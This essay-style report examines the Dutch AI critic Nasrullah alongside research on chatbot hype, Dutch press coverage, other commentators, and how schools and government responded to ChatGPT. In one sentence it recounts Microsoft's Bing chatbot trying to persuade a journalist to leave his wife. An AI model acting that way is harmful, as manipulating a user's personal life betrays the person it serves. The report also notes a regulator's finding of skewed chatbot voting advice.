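Nasrullah usually aims his criticism of AI hype at the companies. He dismisses both their extinction warnings and their promises of a glorious future. According to the description of his AI lecture at Speakers Academy, the same companies are also competing fiercely to build the technology. Their conduct is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show whether the warnings or the promises are true. A company that sincerely feared the technology might still build it, for instance because it expected less careful rivals to build it first.

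On 27 May 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began using Europeans' public posts and photos to train its chatbot, Meta AI. The company said this would help the chatbot understand European languages and cultures, and that it would use only public data. In an interview on the national television news, Nasrullah replied that public posts still reflect private parts of people's lives. According to ECDA's *Is your public post really public?* (2025), he also argued that users had never meaningfully agreed to let Meta build a commercial product from their posts.

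Meta's statement and Nasrullah's reply can both be true. Anyone may be able to see a holiday photo from 2012, but the person who posted it could not have foreseen that a company would train a chatbot on it. Meta let users object, but it used the posts of everyone who did not, including people who had never heard of the plan. Nasrullah's argument holds regardless of how well the chatbot works.

Nasrullah has said much less about the journalists, schools and governments that repeat AI companies' claims than about the companies themselves. In his 2023 headline, he warned readers about the hype but did not name anyone who spread it. He later criticized politicians for having AI write their speeches, not for repeating company claims.

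### How ChatGPT became a sensation

In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) asks who started the excitement about chatbots and who spread it. Bareis, a researcher at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, defines hype more narrowly than most people do, as a social process in which people use emotion to stage and circulate an exaggerated, implausible promise of value. Hype in this sense needs "hypers" who gain from the exaggeration and an audience that passes it on.

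Bareis argues that hypers are bullshitters in the sense used by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that liars care about the truth because they want to hide it, while bullshitters don't care either way. Such indifference is hard to prove from public texts, since a sincere enthusiast and an indifferent salesman can write the same sentence.

The study draws on three kinds of material from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis read the websites of six chatbots, including archived versions, and the public statements of 17 prominent technology figures, all of them men. Bareis also searched *The New York Times* for "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "chatbot", which gave 866 results with some overlap, and kept 86 articles, mainly about what chatbots could do. Bareis looked for recurring metaphors, motifs and stories in this material and found four elements of hype.

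Bareis uses the term "strategic ignorance" for the way companies presented a program that predicts words as if it were a store of knowledge. ChatGPT's landing page had the line "Ask me anything", and Meta AI's had almost the same one, though the pages for Gemini, WatsonX and Le Chat were more restrained. Bareis says the providers failed to make the limits of chatbots clear. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which warned in its launch announcement that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. Still, visitors who saw only the landing page had little reason to expect the nonsense that ChatGPT gave Nasrullah at chess.

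Another element is fascination with the "weird and eerie". Three days after the launch, Elon Musk called ChatGPT "scary good". In February 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Bareis argues that alarm feeds hype as much as praise does, because both make the software look like a powerful being. Nasrullah counters both alarm and praise by calling the software "stupid".

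The newspaper also described the companies' rivalry as a battle, with headlines about an "arms race". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes worried him, and Bareis concludes that the metaphor came more from the newspaper than from the executives. If so, some of the hype came from journalists who weren't selling chatbots, and criticizing only the companies overlooks the journalists' role. The rivalry itself was real, though, since Microsoft built ChatGPT's technology into its search engine and Google developed its own chatbot in response.

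The last element, "crossing the line of the normal", covers promises of salvation and warnings of apocalypse. In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, but no company did. In May a second statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis argues that the warnings drew attention away from present problems, such as misinformation and a few companies' control over models and data. Nasrullah similarly calls such warnings marketing.

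Bareis's own account includes a case that doesn't fit this view well. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, helped draft a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable. The big technology companies may well enjoy the attention that vague warnings bring, but they lobbied against this bill, which was a serious response to those warnings. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

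The study gives good evidence of how writers and executives built up the excitement, but it does little to establish how much of the coverage was hype, because Bareis selected articles for their subject and did not count how many were sensational. Bareis also acknowledges that the study leaves out investment and share prices, where hype might have had its largest effects.

Bareis advises critics to ignore hypers, or to question why they get a platform at all, since even a rational rebuttal feeds the "attention machine". By that standard, Nasrullah's column was a mistake, because it gave ChatGPT more publicity even while attacking it. But ignoring the claims would have left them untested, and readers who were already hearing about ChatGPT everywhere could learn something from a failed chess game.

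### Whether Dutch journalists did the same

None of Bareis's material is Dutch. *The New York Times* is read and imitated worldwide, but its habits aren't evidence of how Dutch newsrooms work. In late 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch, Ontwerpen aan de Journalistiek's *Bepaalt journalistieke aandacht voor AI het denken in Nederland?* ("Does journalistic attention to AI determine thinking in the Netherlands?") noted that nobody had yet studied which AI narratives Dutch journalists upheld or criticised. Its publisher is a research group at a Dutch school of journalism. Researchers at Radboud University had only identified the broad themes of Dutch coverage.

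Studies of American and British coverage found that journalists presented AI as a solution to many social problems and gave companies plenty of space to promote their products. Research on other new technologies found that journalists tend to describe benefits as progress for society and drawbacks as risks to individuals. This can make a shared problem look like a private one. A reader who learns that a chatbot might mislead "you" will think more about checking its answers than about whether a company should have released it.

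Before ChatGPT existed, the Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the Dutch government, said that excessive expectations and exaggerated fears distorted public debate about AI, and called for more realism. Nasrullah similarly rejects predictions of both a glorious future and the end of humanity. The council's judgement was about the debate as a whole, though, and does not show what newspapers contributed.

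When ChatGPT turned one, the public broadcaster NOS reported that companies were busy with the program but also cautious. In *Algemeen Dagblad*, the journalist Edwin van der Aa predicted that stronger, affordable models and models that handled both text and images would arrive within six to twelve months. He added that developers were quietly experimenting with smell and taste. *Ontwerpen aan de Journalistiek* treats such passages as subtle promotion of a desirable future, but apart from smell and taste, the prediction was right. A month before the article, the title of Nasrullah's first podcast episode had said that ChatGPT would not get much better. On this point, Van der Aa informed readers better than Nasrullah's sceptical series did.

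Journalists may also depend on the companies they cover. Hannes Cools, an assistant professor of communication science, told D-ITP (2026) that Dutch news media rely heavily on American technology companies for email, search and social media. He compares this to being on a digital drip, and sees a danger to democracy if foreign companies control the drip. This dependence gives the companies leverage, but it is not evidence that they have used it to get kinder coverage.

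### What came true and what has not paid off

Some statements that critics called hype now look more accurate. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it in 2026. Scientists and campaign groups accused her of hyping AI, and Bareis cites the remark as an example of politicians adopting the industry's vision. After the AI proofs of 2026, von der Leyen looks closer to the truth than her critics, at least in mathematics.

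Her forecast was also vague enough that many failures would not disprove it, since she did not say which kind of reasoning she meant. Other claims can't be checked at all. In January 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the benefits of AI could be "so unbelievably good" that he found them hard to imagine. Nasrullah has good reason to object to such promises, but he can't refute them either.

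Surveys by McKinsey, a consulting firm that also advises businesses on AI, have found that only a minority of companies report any effect of AI on their operating profit. This counts against promises of quick returns and supports the doubts Nasrullah expressed in 2026 about the hundreds of billions going into the technology.

It is much weaker evidence about what the models can do. Companies often have to reorganise work before a new tool saves them money, and competition may pass the savings on to customers. A count of companies that report any effect treats a tiny gain the same as a transformation. Figures from technology companies can mislead in the opposite direction. Wiggers cites a 2025 report in which Microsoft said that AI generated up to 30% of its new code. Even if this is accurate, more code doesn't necessarily mean more products that people will pay for.

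### Other Dutch commentators

Scepticism about ChatGPT appeared in the Netherlands within weeks of its launch. On 22 December 2022, Piek Vossen, a professor of computational lexicology at VU Amsterdam, said in *Professor Piek Vossen* (de Jong, 2022) that he did not understand the fuss. He saw ChatGPT as only a somewhat better version of earlier systems, neither revolutionary nor a new approach. He called it a waste of time and feared that it could mean the end of the internet.

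Vossen was right that ChatGPT built on earlier models. But a series of modest technical steps can feel like a leap, and even specialists were surprised. Frank van Harmelen, an AI researcher at the same university, had said the day before the launch that natural conversation with a computer about any subject might take another ten years. He told VU Amsterdam that ChatGPT left him "dumbfounded" and that he gave up forecasting that day. He still calls Altman's expectations unrealistic and opposes the constant expansion of data centres.

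Much of the early criticism was about the people promoting ChatGPT. A columnist on the trade site Computable complained that trendwatchers were competing on talk shows to explain the "next big thing", with weak examples such as pupils generating their own essays. In *Het tomeloze technologische vooruitgangsoptimisme* ("Boundless optimism about technological progress"; *NRC*, 2023), the historian Beatrice de Graaf argued, according to the summary, that people presented AI with far too much optimism and left no time for reflection. *The ChatGPT hype*, a blog post at the HAN University of Applied Sciences, describes grand statements about education but few good examples of ChatGPT in use. It also calls the program a "bullshit generator", whereas Bareis applies the word "bullshit" to the program's promoters.

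A contributor to the magazine Accountant (2023) went further, declaring ChatGPT "a hundred percent hype" and predicting that it would perfectly follow the curve popularised by the consultancy Gartner, from euphoria through disappointment to a quiet revival. Bareis notes that critics regard this curve as folk theory without an empirical basis. It is also a convenient forecast, because early success counts as euphoria and late success as revival.

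Emiel Krahmer, a language researcher at Tilburg University, gave ChatGPT more credit, calling it "a big thing" in his field and praising its faultless language. In Tilburg University's *ChatGPT is a pleaser through and through*, he also warned that its makers had trained it to be friendly and helpful, which does not make it truthful. His account explains better than the word "stupid" why ChatGPT kept responding confidently in Nasrullah's chess game when it should have admitted that it was lost.

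By 2025 *Trouw* was publishing a wide range of views on AI. Tim Demedts offered "three arguments for refusing to use AI", while Erdinç Saçan and Barend Last argued that anyone who lumps all AI together misses its potential. The columnist Ronit van Tijn Palache described a night-time conversation with ChatGPT that brought relief. In November the paper published the opinion piece *Leer studenten hoe AI denkt* (Bod, 2025), under a full headline saying that universities should teach students how AI thinks, "namely not".

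Nasrullah's position is between those of Demedts and the enthusiasts. He wants people to work out when a tool such as ChatGPT is useful rather than refuse it altogether. He also distinguishes between kinds of AI, and sees value in carefully tested systems for detecting cancer.

It is difficult to say how much Nasrullah shaped this debate. Vossen's dismissal came before his column, and many of the other critics wrote in the same months. Wiggers discussed the column in his lecture, but he already knew Nasrullah's work, having been a guest on his podcast. The television interview about Meta gave Nasrullah a large audience, but it is unclear whether it changed viewers' minds.

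### Schools, universities and government

Teachers had to respond to ChatGPT before anyone could settle these arguments. In *The impact of a new ‘writing robot’*, published by Tilburg's university newspaper Univers, a researcher reported that ChatGPT had scored nine out of ten on an exam. This is hard to reconcile with calling it "really very stupid", though an exam on well-known material favours a program trained on vast amounts of text. In Maastricht University's *Why ChatGPT has generated so much hype*, scholars warned against accusing students of cheating too quickly. One of them, Massimiliano Simons, said "Tell me what you think about AI and I tell you who you are", because he thought that people mostly brought their existing concerns to the subject.

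Schools disagree about how to respond to AI. An article in de Volkskrant describes one group that sees AI lessons as necessary preparation for the future and another that wants restraint. The second group fears that children who hand over thinking and creative work to AI too early will lose concentration, motivation and independence. It also worries about privacy and reliance on large technology companies. The panel at the 2025 university debate in which Nasrullah took part weighed this reliance against the convenience of the companies' products. According to ECDA, the big platforms are easy to use and scale up, but universities fear being unable to switch supplier and losing control of their data.

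The Dutch government first turned to regulation. Van Huffelen (2023), the state secretary for digitalisation, compared technology with medicines, food and cars, which makers must have tested and approved before selling them. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT first and learned from the public's use of it. Van Huffelen pointed to the Digital Services Act, a European law that had applied to the 19 largest platforms and search engines since August 2023. These included Bing but not ChatGPT.

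In December 2023, the Dutch government told national civil servants not to use chatbots such as ChatGPT if it had no contract for them and their use risked breaking privacy or copyright law. It published a general vision on generative AI the following month, and in April 2025 it replaced the early rules with a policy that allows the technology under conditions. The new policy is closer to Nasrullah's advice to judge each use separately than to a ban or unrestricted use.

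The privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested one such use shortly before the October 2025 parliamentary election. It asked four chatbots for voting advice and compared their answers with the results of established Dutch voting guides. The chatbots put either the radical-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. Some other parties almost never came first, even when the user's views matched their positions.

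The regulator warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice. Its test is some of the best Dutch evidence for Nasrullah's concern about convincing but unreliable answers, because voters who ask for advice often don't know which party fits them, so they can't easily tell when the answer is wrong.
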